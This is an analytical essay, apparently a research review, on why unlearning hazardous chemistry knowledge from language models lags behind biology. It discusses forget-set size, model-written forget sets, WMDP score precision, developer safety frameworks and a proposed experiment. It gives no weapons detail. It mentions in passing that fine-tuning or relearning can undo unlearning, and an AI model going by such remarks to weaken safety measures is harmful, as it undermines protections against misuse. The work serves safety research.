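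They drew random subsets of 1%, 5% and 10% from the biology forget set and used each to unlearn Zephyr-7B with RMU, repeating every test with five random draws. With longer training, 5% of the text lowered the WMDP-Bio score almost as far as the full set did. 1% was also enough, but it took more than 70 passes through the text, whereas RMU normally makes one. MMLU scores held up in both cases. The full set probably means the 600 articles that RMU normally uses, in which case 5% is 30 papers and 1% is six. If it means the whole collection, 5% is still over 1,200 papers.

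Zhu and colleagues also used very little text. They trained RMU for 50 or 100 steps with four samples per step, and cut each sample off at 512 tokens. Each run therefore used at most 400 samples, or about 150,000 words, which is roughly the length of 30 of the PubMed papers. With the expert-chosen biology text, this was enough to reduce Llama-3-8B's score on WMDP-Bio from 71.0 to 27.8.

Pal and colleagues found the same effect with the unlearning method NPO and on a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books, but they did not test chemistry. The main difficulty in applying their result to chemistry is that a random 5% of a large, well-chosen collection still covers the subject fairly evenly, while the only 30 papers a chemistry team could find might all be on one narrow topic. Pal and colleagues also warn that models unlearned from small subsets may be more vulnerable to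 relearning.

They explain the effect by showing that keywords taken from the forget set produce much of the unlearning on their own. If RMU responds mostly to a subject's vocabulary, a forget set might work without containing any instructions. That would make the text safer, because a list of terms is much less useful to an attacker than a paper that describes a procedure.

### Forget sets written by language models

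Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this by having a language model write the forget set. Their procedure requires only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, first lists ten subfields. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, 800 in all. It then writes five textbook chapters for every bullet point. The team splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest. They produced sets for biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels, but not for chemistry, and released the data and code.

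They compared these textbook sets with the expert-chosen text from WMDP and with two cheaper alternatives. One was existing text that a language model had classified under the general field, such as biology or computer science. The other was a list of key facts from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives WMDP accuracy after RMU, averaged over the three best settings for each set.

| Forget set | Mistral-7B, biology | Llama-3-8B, biology | Mistral-7B, cybersecurity | Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity |
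|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 71.0 | 41.5 | 46.8 |
| Expert-chosen | 30.9 | 27.8 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| Textbook | 30.9 | 49.2 | 24.4 | 26.6 |
| Classified text | 31.7 | 56.7 | 26.6 | 46.7 |
| Key facts | 45.7 | 71.2 | 23.0 | 39.9 |

On Mistral-7B, the textbook sets matched the expert-chosen ones. On Llama-3-8B, the cybersecurity textbook came close, but the biology textbook removed only 47% of the above-chance accuracy, while the PubMed papers removed 94%. Zhu and colleagues call their sets comparable to expert-chosen text overall, which overstates the biology result on Llama-3-8B. The key facts had no effect on that model in biology, so a subject's vocabulary isn't always enough.

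The textbook text looks harmless. One printed example from the biosecurity set discusses working with local communities, and another describes the role of tea in Asian cultures. Text of this kind still lowered Mistral-7B's score on questions about dangerous pathogens almost to chance. It also reduced related knowledge less than the PubMed papers did, with accuracy on college biology falling from 72.9% to 66.0% rather than to 60.4%.

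Li and colleagues had already shown that ordinary textbooks can serve as forget sets. For their practice tasks on economics, law and physics, they split openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level, into paragraphs and left out most equations and exercises. RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the target subjects to between 27.0% and 27.8%. The side effects varied widely. Unlearning economics lowered accuracy on econometrics from 45.6% to 41.2%, while unlearning law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%.

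A chemistry dataset made in either way would be safe to publish, but unlearning with it might remove too much knowledge. Open chemistry textbooks mostly teach the general chemistry that a developer wants to keep. A model-written textbook on "chemical security" would be closer to the target, and the procedure for making one isn't limited to biology or cybersecurity. It is unknown whether unlearning with such a textbook would lower the WMDP-Chem score, or how it would affect the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry.

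The elaborate procedure may not be necessary for RMU. Zhu and colleagues removed the procedure's stages one by one and found that the full version gave the best balance of forgetting and retained ability in biology, averaged over two models and three unlearning methods. With RMU, however, chapters that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the subject name alone gave a better balance than the full version on both models. They also lowered the WMDP-Bio score further, to 25.1 on Mistral-7B and 40.9 on Llama-3-8B.

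A model can generate the text used for its own unlearning. Zhu and colleagues tested this with representation rerouting, a method that pushes the activations on forget text away from their original direction. Using a biology textbook that Mistral-7B had generated lowered that model's score to 27.2, compared with 31.8 for a textbook generated by GPT-4o-mini. For Llama-3-8B, its own textbook was less effective, giving a score of 53.1 compared with 37.7. A developer could use the same approach for chemistry without publishing anything. A model with enough knowledge of hazardous chemistry to need unlearning should be able to generate text about it, so a shortage of published papers need not stop the developer.

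These experiments also suggest that Max Entropy may be more sensitive than RMU to the quality of the forget text. That could be another reason why it failed on chemistry for Tamirisa and colleagues while RMU succeeded with the same private chemistry set. When Zhu and colleagues tried a version of Max Entropy on Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model, the PubMed papers lowered its biology score from 72.8 to 47.1, but the textbook set left it at 72.7. The same textbook set had partly worked with RMU on Llama-3-8B. The explanation is uncertain, because Max Entropy also failed in cybersecurity on Llama-3.1-8B with every forget set, including the expert-chosen one.

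### A shortage of text that is safe to share

The private set shows that usable chemistry text exists, but outside researchers still cannot download an expert-chosen set. This may be why the MRP experiments, and probably the *ICCU* baselines, used WMDP samples for training instead.

The lack of a public set of chemistry text probably explains part of why there are fewer papers on chemistry unlearning than on biology unlearning, since a chemistry project must start with weeks of preparation and perhaps a safety review. Zhu and colleagues estimate that expert curation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This seems too high for the text alone, because the figure in the WMDP paper, which they cite, is the cost of developing the questions.

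A shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also pass over text they could have used. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) presents a defence against jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and undesired knowledge. Its introduction mentions chemical weapons as an example of what a jailbreak can extract, and its method section uses bioweapons to explain why unlearning data is hard to collect. But its main results on hazardous knowledge cover only cybersecurity, although the biology forget set had been available for more than a year.

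## The view that chemistry was a lower priority

Chemistry unlearning may also lag because the researchers who began the work on unlearning hazardous knowledge thought chemistry mattered less than biology, and later researchers followed their example. This could be true even if chemistry is no harder to unlearn.

### A benefit weighed against a cost

Li and colleagues wrote that they were "more uncertain" whether unlearning chemistry was worth the loss of general capabilities, but they did not conclude that it would do more harm than good.

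The benefit in this judgement has two parts, so the whole comparison can be written as

$$\Delta p \cdot H > C$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much unlearning lowers the probability of an attack, $H$ is the harm an attack would do, and $C$ is the value of the harmless abilities the model loses. Li and colleagues don't use a formula, but their doubt about chemistry must concern at least one of these quantities.

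They measured none of them for chemistry. They did not run chemistry unlearning, so they had no figure for how much it would reduce the model's other abilities. The four MMLU subjects they used to check for damage to related knowledge were all in biology or computing.

Their nearest evidence on how much damage chemistry unlearning might do comes from physics, one of the three practice tasks. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's physics subjects from 38.8% to 27.0%, while its score on all of MMLU, including those subjects, fell from 58.6% to 57.1%. Accuracy on high-school and college mathematics, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 34.6% to 29.2%, losing more than half of its margin above chance. Unlearning chemistry could likewise do little harm overall but noticeable harm in the closest subject, though a forget set about weapons would be much narrower than a set of physics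 textbooks.

Tamirisa and colleagues later measured a small loss of capability outside chemistry in Llama-3-8B, so the worry about general capabilities looks exaggerated for that model. It is still unknown how much ordinary chemistry the model loses.

The risk of losing useful knowledge is also unlikely to have been the whole reason in 2024, because Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity despite a similar worry. They write that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, and that biology may therefore be the part of WMDP best suited to unlearning. The models also knew enough chemistry to make unlearning worthwhile, since all three scored higher on the chemistry questions than on the cybersecurity questions.

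Their argument for biology is that some of its hazardous knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is useful mainly for offence. A model could lose that knowledge without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures. It seems a model could lose the history of chemical weapons programmes just as easily, but they don't discuss this.

### How many attacks unlearning could prevent

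Unlearning would prevent few chemical attacks if most attackers fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The chemical threat model includes several such obstacles, from obtaining materials to moving the product past security checks.

Biology has practical obstacles too, and Li and colleagues answer this objection for biology in an appendix. They first reply that the obstacles may shrink as laboratories automate, companies take on outsourced experiments and amateurs gain access to equipment. They also argue that some knowledge, such as knowledge of weaknesses in DNA order screening, helps people get around the obstacles. Finally, they argue that knowing about more dangerous threats can raise the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain.

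The corresponding appendix on chemistry contains no such defence, but the second reply also applies well to chemistry. WMDP-Chem has 41 questions on sourcing and 15 on avoiding detection, which would have little point if knowledge didn't help with these problems. Automation and outsourcing could also make chemical work easier, although transport and deployment would remain difficult. The third reply is the least certain for chemistry because it depends on how much damage a more dangerous chemical weapon could do.

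OpenAI doesn't seem to regard the practical obstacles in chemistry as decisive. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, cites physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, such as access to fissile material. OpenAI gives these barriers and the secrecy of the necessary information as part of the reason it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But it groups chemical threats with biological ones as the two kinds its safeguards in this area mainly address.

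### The scale of chemical and biological harm

A stronger reason to put biology first is that some pathogens spread from person to person. A toxic chemical harms the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants more victims generally needs more of it or a better way to disperse it. An outbreak can grow without further effort by the attacker. If each case leads to two more, ten initial cases produce more than 10,000 new ones in the tenth round of transmission.

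Past death tolls give a rough sense of the difference. The 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than twenty people, while COVID-19 killed millions. But chemical weapons killed tens of thousands in the First World War, and no attacker is known to have caused a pandemic. The case for prioritizing biology therefore rests on the harm a biological attack could do rather than on past attacks.

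Li and colleagues focus their biology questions on transmissible agents that could cause a pandemic, and include only some information on highly lethal agents that don't spread, such as anthrax. They believe that most of the emerging risk from biotechnology comes from easier access to transmissible agents and the ability to modify them. Like a chemical weapon, an agent that doesn't spread mostly harms only the people exposed to it. Their priorities therefore seem to depend more on whether a weapon spreads than on whether it is biological or chemical.

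The same priority appears in their appendix on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. They write that bioweapons could cause a catastrophic pandemic and possibly the collapse of civilisation, and that cyberattacks could cause economic turbulence and political instability, which could make war between great powers more likely. The appendix mentions weapons of mass destruction in general but doesn't discuss chemical weapons separately.

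This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the appendix describes the benefits of the team's own work, and they had unlearned only biology and cybersecurity. They also took chemical weapons seriously enough to write questions about them, citing a 2023 White House order that names chemical weapons among the risks. Still, only 11% of the benchmark's questions are about chemistry.

OpenAI explicitly gives biological evaluations priority over chemical ones "due to the higher potential severity of biological threats". This supports ranking chemistry lower, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more severe biological threats are or compare the probabilities of the two kinds of attack. If chemical attacks were easier to carry out, they could be more frequent, which would offset some of their lower severity.

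The ranking also depends on how much harm counts as severe. In the same framework, OpenAI's definition includes a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A chemical attack could reach that level, but chemical weapons matter much less if the standard is civilisational collapse.

### Chemistry in developers' safety frameworks

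Several AI companies include chemical weapons in the same safety thresholds as biological weapons, which describe capabilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. The companies would have little reason to do this if chemical weapons were a clearly minor concern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has two thresholds for weapons, and both cover chemistry and biology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes Meta's framework as including chemical weapons only in the lower of its two thresholds. The table compares these thresholds with OpenAI's two upper tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

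| Source | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Helping experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Replacing scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
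| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | Spreading medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Spreading high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people |

All three companies treat chemistry and biology alike at the lower threshold but emphasize biology at the higher one. There, Meta drops chemical weapons altogether, and OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous new threat is a biological agent. Anthropic keeps both subjects but specifies in a footnote that it means weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. A chemical weapon would have difficulty meeting that standard because it doesn't spread from person to person.

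Anthropic has continued to treat chemical and biological weapons together through several policy revisions. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold for CBRN help to moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit its threat model better, without separating the two.

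OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also groups biological and chemical applications together among the areas the company tracks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked area can't be deployed until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risk. Dangerous help with chemistry could therefore delay a release, as dangerous help with biology could.

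The tests behind these frameworks focus more on biology than chemistry. Meta's team assessed knowledge and experimental design under the heading "Chemical & Biological", but described both as areas of biology. It listed eight test collections and identified only WMDP as including chemistry. The others include the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capability Test.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could design DNA fragments that would pass a supplier's screening, and also tested it on unusual biological knowledge and computational biology. A biosecurity expert spent two days exploring whether the model could help with bioweapons. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers the next version, lists only biological results under "CBRN evaluations" in its table of contents, but it is a short supplement and may not cover everything Anthropic tested.

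A more recent example is in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risk. The latest automated evaluation for the higher threshold that its reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design test introduced in May 2026. RNA design is a biological task, although the threshold also covers new chemical weapons.

These testing choices fit OpenAI's stated priority, but they could also reflect which tests already exist. Biology has several public benchmarks for laboratory skills, and a company that wants an equivalent for chemistry may have to build one.

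The companies' safeguards cover both chemistry and biology. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. For the lower threshold, its policy lists classifiers that detect dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, and continuing tests for jailbreaks, but not unlearning.

Adding chemistry to a classifier has fewer drawbacks than unlearning it. A classifier may block a chemist's legitimate question, but the model's knowledge stays intact, and the company can exempt the chemist or correct the classifier later. Unlearning may damage the knowledge for everyone who uses that version of the model. A company could therefore reasonably use classifiers to protect against chemical misuse and still share Li and colleagues' doubt about unlearning chemistry.

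Classifiers that run on a company's servers don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Changing the weights or filtering the training data is therefore more attractive for such models, although fine-tuning can reverse standard unlearning. The frameworks show that companies take chemical risk seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether the benefits of chemistry unlearning would outweigh its drawbacks.

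### From one team's choice to a convention

Most of the later papers that leave chemistry out use the same two subjects as Li and colleagues. The researchers may have reached the same judgement independently, but the benchmark's presentation made it easy to copy the choice of subjects without noticing the reason for it.

The abstract of the 2024 paper presents WMDP as a benchmark for unlearning and reports that RMU reduces performance on it, but does not mention that the experiments excluded chemistry. In the public announcement of the first release, Li and colleagues likewise wrote that CUT, their earlier method, reduced performance on WMDP questions to chance. Someone who read only the announcement would reasonably assume this included the chemistry questions. The paper explains the exclusion only in its section on RMU.

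Following the original experiments also saves work. A new unlearning method needs to be compared with RMU, and the 2024 paper provides RMU results for biology and cybersecurity on three models. A team that uses the same subjects can compare its scores with these results and train on the released text. Adding chemistry would mean searching for new RMU settings and running every competing method again. The extra subject may seem to add little to a paper whose main claim is that a new method works better.

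Researchers usually pair biology with cybersecurity, which is some evidence that they copied the choice of subjects from the first experiments. A team that ranked subjects by the severity of a possible attack might choose biology alone. So might a team that wanted to avoid removing dual-use knowledge, since Li and colleagues considered cybersecurity especially dual-use.

The evidence can't show whether other researchers left out chemistry by convention or for lack of text, because Li and colleagues released hazardous text only for the two subjects they unlearned. The two causes probably reinforced each other. The team had less reason to prepare a chemistry forget set once it had decided not to unlearn chemistry, and without that set it was easier for others to leave chemistry out too.

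The convention was never universal. Tamirisa and colleagues, some of whom contributed to WMDP, applied unlearning to chemistry in the same year despite the original doubt.

The reasons for that doubt may also have changed. In 2024, Li and colleagues were deciding whether to unlearn chemistry from models such as Zephyr-7B, which answered fewer than half of the chemistry questions correctly. According to the Mythos 5.1 review, Anthropic now treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. That judgement covers both kinds of weapon together, so it doesn't show how much the models would help with chemical weapons alone. But if models have become better at helping with chemical weapons as well as biological ones, unlearning chemistry would prevent more harm now than in 2024, and a research group that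 still leaves it out by habit would be relying on an outdated estimate of the benefit.

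## Which results would tell the explanations apart

The four explanations for chemistry's lag could all be partly true, since a subject may be both hard to unlearn and neglected. But they predict different results, so experiments could show which matter most.

### Where the predictions differ

In the table, "gap" means that unlearning removes less hazardous knowledge, or spares less harmless knowledge, in chemistry than in biology.

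| Explanation | Does chemistry unlearning fail when tried? | Does it damage ordinary chemistry more than biology unlearning damages ordinary biology? | Does better text close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemistry is scattered through ordinary text | Partly, if the forget set misses many kinds of source | Yes, if the forget set contains harmless passages | Yes, if someone sorts the text passage by passage |
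| It rests on general reaction knowledge | Not necessarily, but the model may work out answers it has lost | Yes | No |
| There is too little suitable text | Yes with poor text, no with good text | No, once the text is good | Yes |
| Chemistry had lower priority | No | No | There is no gap to close |

RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's score on WMDP-Chem to 27.5%, which is evidence against the claim that chemistry can't be unlearned at all. But this one success does little to show which of the four explanations is right, because the experiment used a private forget set that was evidently good enough, and all four are consistent with success under those conditions.

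Damage to ordinary chemistry is more informative. Removing harmless passages from the forget set should reduce this damage if hazardous chemistry is scattered among them, because those passages would be its cause. It should make little difference if hazardous chemistry rests on general reaction knowledge, because the damage would then come from the overlap between the two inside the model.

Better text should help under both the scatter view and the shortage view. Under the shortage view, a team needs more documents, while under the scatter view it needs to separate the hazardous passages from the harmless ones in the documents it has. An experimenter can vary the amount of text and the sorting separately to see which matters.

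The priority view attributes the lag to researchers' priorities, so it predicts that chemistry will behave like biology in every test. Finding no difference would support this view only if the experiment was precise enough to detect one, and most existing tests aren't.

### How precise a 408-question test is

A model that had lost all its chemistry and guessed on all 408 questions of WMDP-Chem would get 102 right on average, but luck could easily make it 95 or 110. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy score is

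$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy as a fraction and $n$ is the number of questions. With $p = 0.25$, this gives 4.2 percentage points for chemistry and 2.4 for biology.

| | WMDP-Chem | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 408 | 1,273 |
| Margin at the chance level | 4.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Correct answers that guessing would usually give | 85 to 119 | 288 to 348 |
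| Llama-3-8B after RMU | 27.5%, or about 112 correct | 31.2%, or about 397 correct |

The chemistry score is within the range of guessing, while the biology score is far above it. But the chemistry score has a margin of 4.3 points, so the model's true accuracy in chemistry could be anywhere from about 23% to 32%. That range includes the biology score of 31.2%, so the two scores don't establish that RMU removed hazardous chemistry completely and hazardous biology only partly.

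The share of above-chance accuracy removed is even less certain, because Llama-3-8B started only 22.8 points above chance in chemistry. Dividing the margin of the final score by the distance from the starting score to chance gives the approximate margin of the share:

$$\text{chemistry: } \frac{4.3}{22.8} \approx 19 \text{ points} \qquad \text{biology: } \frac{2.5}{45.5} \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

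RMU removed 89% (±19 points) of the margin in chemistry and 86% (±6 points) in biology. The uncertainty in the difference is about 20 points, which rules out a very large gap. But if chemistry were noticeably harder to unlearn, with a true share of 75%, for example, this comparison would probably have missed it.

Repeating the unlearning with new random seeds would show how much the result varies from run to run, but the 408 questions would still be a small sample of what the test is meant to represent.

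### Harmless questions in the benchmark

Comparing a score with 25% assumes that ideal unlearning would leave a model guessing on every question. That assumption may not hold for cybersecurity. Easley and Farquhar had a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions rated by hand and judged that 20 test harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions or which program compresses files. A well-unlearned model should still answer these questions correctly.

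The ideal score is therefore a weighted average:

$$\text{ideal score} = (1-h)\cdot 25 + h\cdot a$$

Here $h$ is the share of harmless questions and $a$ is the model's accuracy on them, in percent. Easley and Farquhar used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google that scored 58% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning. If it also gets 58% of the harmless questions right, the ideal score is about 30%. If it gets all of them right, which is possible because they tend to be basic, the ideal is about 37%. Easley and Farquhar aimed for this range. Their method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a dangerous instruction as if it were a harmless one. It lowered the score to 37%, and RMU lowered it to about 34%.

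By the same reasoning, if a model is equally accurate on harmless and hazardous questions, ideal unlearning removes $1-h$ of its above-chance accuracy, whatever its starting score. For WMDP-Cyber that is about 84%. On Llama-3-8B, RMU removed 79% and LLMU 88%, so both were close to the ideal. TAR removed 107%, which suggests that it also erased harmless computing knowledge.

The 84% figure is rough. The sample has only 128 questions, so the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 9% to 22%. Other raters might also disagree about which questions are harmless.

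Chemistry and biology need their own audits, because their shares of harmless questions may differ from the one in cybersecurity and from each other. The choice matters a good deal for the chemistry result on Llama-3-8B:

| Assumed share of harmless chemistry questions | Ideal score for Llama-3-8B | What 27.5% would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | Nearly complete removal |
| 16%, as in the cybersecurity sample | 28.6% | About the right amount removed |
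| 31%, if every "general knowledge" question is harmless | 32.1% | Some harmless chemistry removed too |

These differences are within or close to the margin of error, so we can't tell from the score alone which row is right. The last row is an extreme case, since Li and colleagues wrote even the general questions with a chemical attack in mind. But if chemistry has more harmless questions than biology, removing equal shares from both would mean that unlearning did more collateral damage in chemistry. That would support the scatter view or the reaction-knowledge view, even though the scores look the same.

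### The missing score for ordinary chemistry

The most direct evidence would be a model's accuracy on ordinary chemistry before and after it unlearns hazardous chemistry. Llama-3-8B's score for retained knowledge doesn't provide this, because it leaves out the MMLU subjects related to the unlearned domain. Tamirisa and colleagues don't list those subjects, but they evidently left out different ones for biology and chemistry, since the original model scores 67.3% on the remaining subjects in one case and 68.2% in the other.

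MMLU has 203 test questions on high-school chemistry and 100 on college chemistry. The team most likely excluded both subjects from the published score. Even if they were included, they make up only about 2% of the test, so a drop in chemistry accuracy from 50% to 25% would lower the overall score by about half a point. RMU's chemistry run lowered the published score by 0.6 points, which could in principle reflect the loss of almost all the ordinary chemistry that MMLU tests.

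Anyone who still has the chemistry-unlearned models could fill this gap in an afternoon by running the 303 questions. The test would require no hazardous text, and the results could be published safely. The margin of error would be about 10 points for college chemistry alone and nearly 6 for both subjects together, but a collapse like the one RMU caused in virology would still be obvious.

A moderate loss would be harder to interpret, because the biology and chemistry runs also differed in their settings. For TAR, the team gave resistance to fine-tuning attacks a weight of 4 in biology and 3 in chemistry. Raising that weight from 1 to 4 in biology reduced accuracy on the kept subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%. TAR lowered that accuracy by about 12 points in both the biology and chemistry runs, but the similarity could easily result from the settings.

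### What newer models add

A more knowledgeable model is a better test subject. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) gives scores for four open models, including Meta's Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that specialises in programming. The last column of the table shows the estimated margin of error on the share of chemistry knowledge removed if unlearning lowered each model's chemistry score to 27.5%.

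| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem | Chemistry points above chance | Margin on share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.5 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 19 points |
| CWM | 78.1 | 64.6 | 39.6 | 11 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 40.9 | 11 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 48.3 | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 8 points |

Switching from Llama-3-8B to Llama 4 Maverick would more than halve the uncertainty without adding any questions. It would also make the two subjects easier to compare, because Llama 4 Maverick's chemistry score is 84% as far above chance as its biology score, while Llama-3-8B's was only half as far. Three of the newer models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

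The new scores aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. Meta's team allowed each model up to 65,536 tokens of output, so a model could reason at length before answering, which the standard WMDP test doesn't allow. In their tests, gpt-oss-120b also refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions and 0.6% of the biology questions. If a scorer counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that has only become more cautious will seem to have forgotten something. An unlearning experiment should therefore count refusals separately.

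Unlearning may also be harder in knowledgeable models, as the TRIAGE results for Qwen3-32B suggest. A chemistry failure on such a model would be weak evidence of a problem specific to chemistry unless the same method had worked on that model in biology.

### A matched experiment

Researchers could test the explanations by unlearning biology in one copy of a model and chemistry in another, keeping everything else as similar as possible. CWM would be a practical choice because it is much smaller than the other three newer models and still starts almost 40 points above chance in chemistry. RMU would be a sensible method because more is known about it than about any other.

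Biology and chemistry should get the same number of tuning attempts over the same range of values, rather than identical settings, because a value that suits one forget set may not suit the other. Both should use the same retain set, and each setup needs runs with several random seeds because RMU's target direction is random.

Each subject would need four forget sets:

- a small unsorted set
- a large unsorted set
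- a small set from which experts have removed harmless passages
- a large set sorted in the same way

The small biology and chemistry sets should have the same number of words, and so should the large ones. The small sets have to be very small, since about 30 papers were probably enough to unlearn biology from Zephyr-7B. The chemistry text would have to stay private, as it did in 2024, but the team could publish its size, its kinds of sources and the proportion of passages the experts removed.

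The comparison should be between models that have forgotten equal amounts, as in the entanglement study by Wybitul and colleagues. Saving checkpoints makes this easier. *LLM GAT*, a collection of 64 unlearned models, includes eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods. It reports tests of hazardous biology and general ability but lists no chemistry test. With similar checkpoints for both subjects, an experimenter could find where each model had lost, say, 80% of its above-chance accuracy, after adjusting for the harmless questions, and compare the damage at that point.

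The damage test needs far more questions than MMLU provides. Because the model answers the same questions before and after unlearning, only the answers that change add to the uncertainty. If $d$ is the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and each subject has $n$ questions, the margin on the difference between the chemistry loss and the biology loss is roughly

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

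If 15% of the answers change, the margin of error with 100 questions per subject, the size of MMLU's college chemistry section, is about 11 points, so only a very large difference would be detectable. With 1,000 questions per subject, the margin is 3.4 points. ChemBench could supply many of the chemistry questions, after experts had removed any that test hazardous knowledge.

The hardest part is choosing questions that are equally close to the hazard in both subjects. RMU damaged virology far more than college biology in 2024, so comparing toxicology with college biology would probably make chemistry look much worse off, and comparing college chemistry with virology would probably do the reverse. Each subject should have two sets of harmless questions, one on the general science and one on the specialities nearest the hazard. Experts should choose both sets before anyone sees the results.

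The results could point in several directions:

If unlearning works as well for chemistry as for biology with every forget set, and does no more damage to the model's other abilities, the subject itself isn't the obstacle. The lag would then come from researchers' priorities or from the lack of a public chemistry forget set.

If chemistry unlearning works well only with the large text sets, while biology unlearning works with both the small and large ones, then chemistry needs more text than biology. That would support the shortage view, particularly if sorting made little difference.

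If the unsorted chemistry sets do extra damage and the sorted ones don't, the scatter view is right about the cause. The proportion of passages the experts had to remove would also show how much more mixed the chemistry sources are than the biology sources.

If unlearning still damages ordinary chemistry more than ordinary biology with all four sets, the reaction-knowledge view becomes the most likely explanation. This result would apply only to the model tested, because entanglement depends partly on how a model was trained. Repeating the test on a model from another developer would be useful.

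To test whether a model can work out facts it has lost, the experimenter could score each unlearned model twice, once on its immediate answer and once after it writes out its reasoning. If reasoning restored many more points in chemistry than in biology, a low immediate score would overstate how well chemistry unlearning protects. The experimenter would also need to score the original models both ways, since reasoning may help more in chemistry even without unlearning.

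If biology unlearning also failed, the team would learn nothing about chemistry from the experiment and would have to repeat it with another method or model.

This experiment could not separate low priority from the lack of public text, because both explanations predict that chemistry will unlearn normally once a team has good text and decides to try. A public forget set would be a better test. Someone could use a language model to write a chemical-security textbook free of hazardous detail, check that unlearning it lowers WMDP-Chem scores, and release it. If new papers soon began to report chemistry results, the missing text was probably the main obstacle. If they continued to test only biology and cybersecurity, habit and priorities would be the better explanation.
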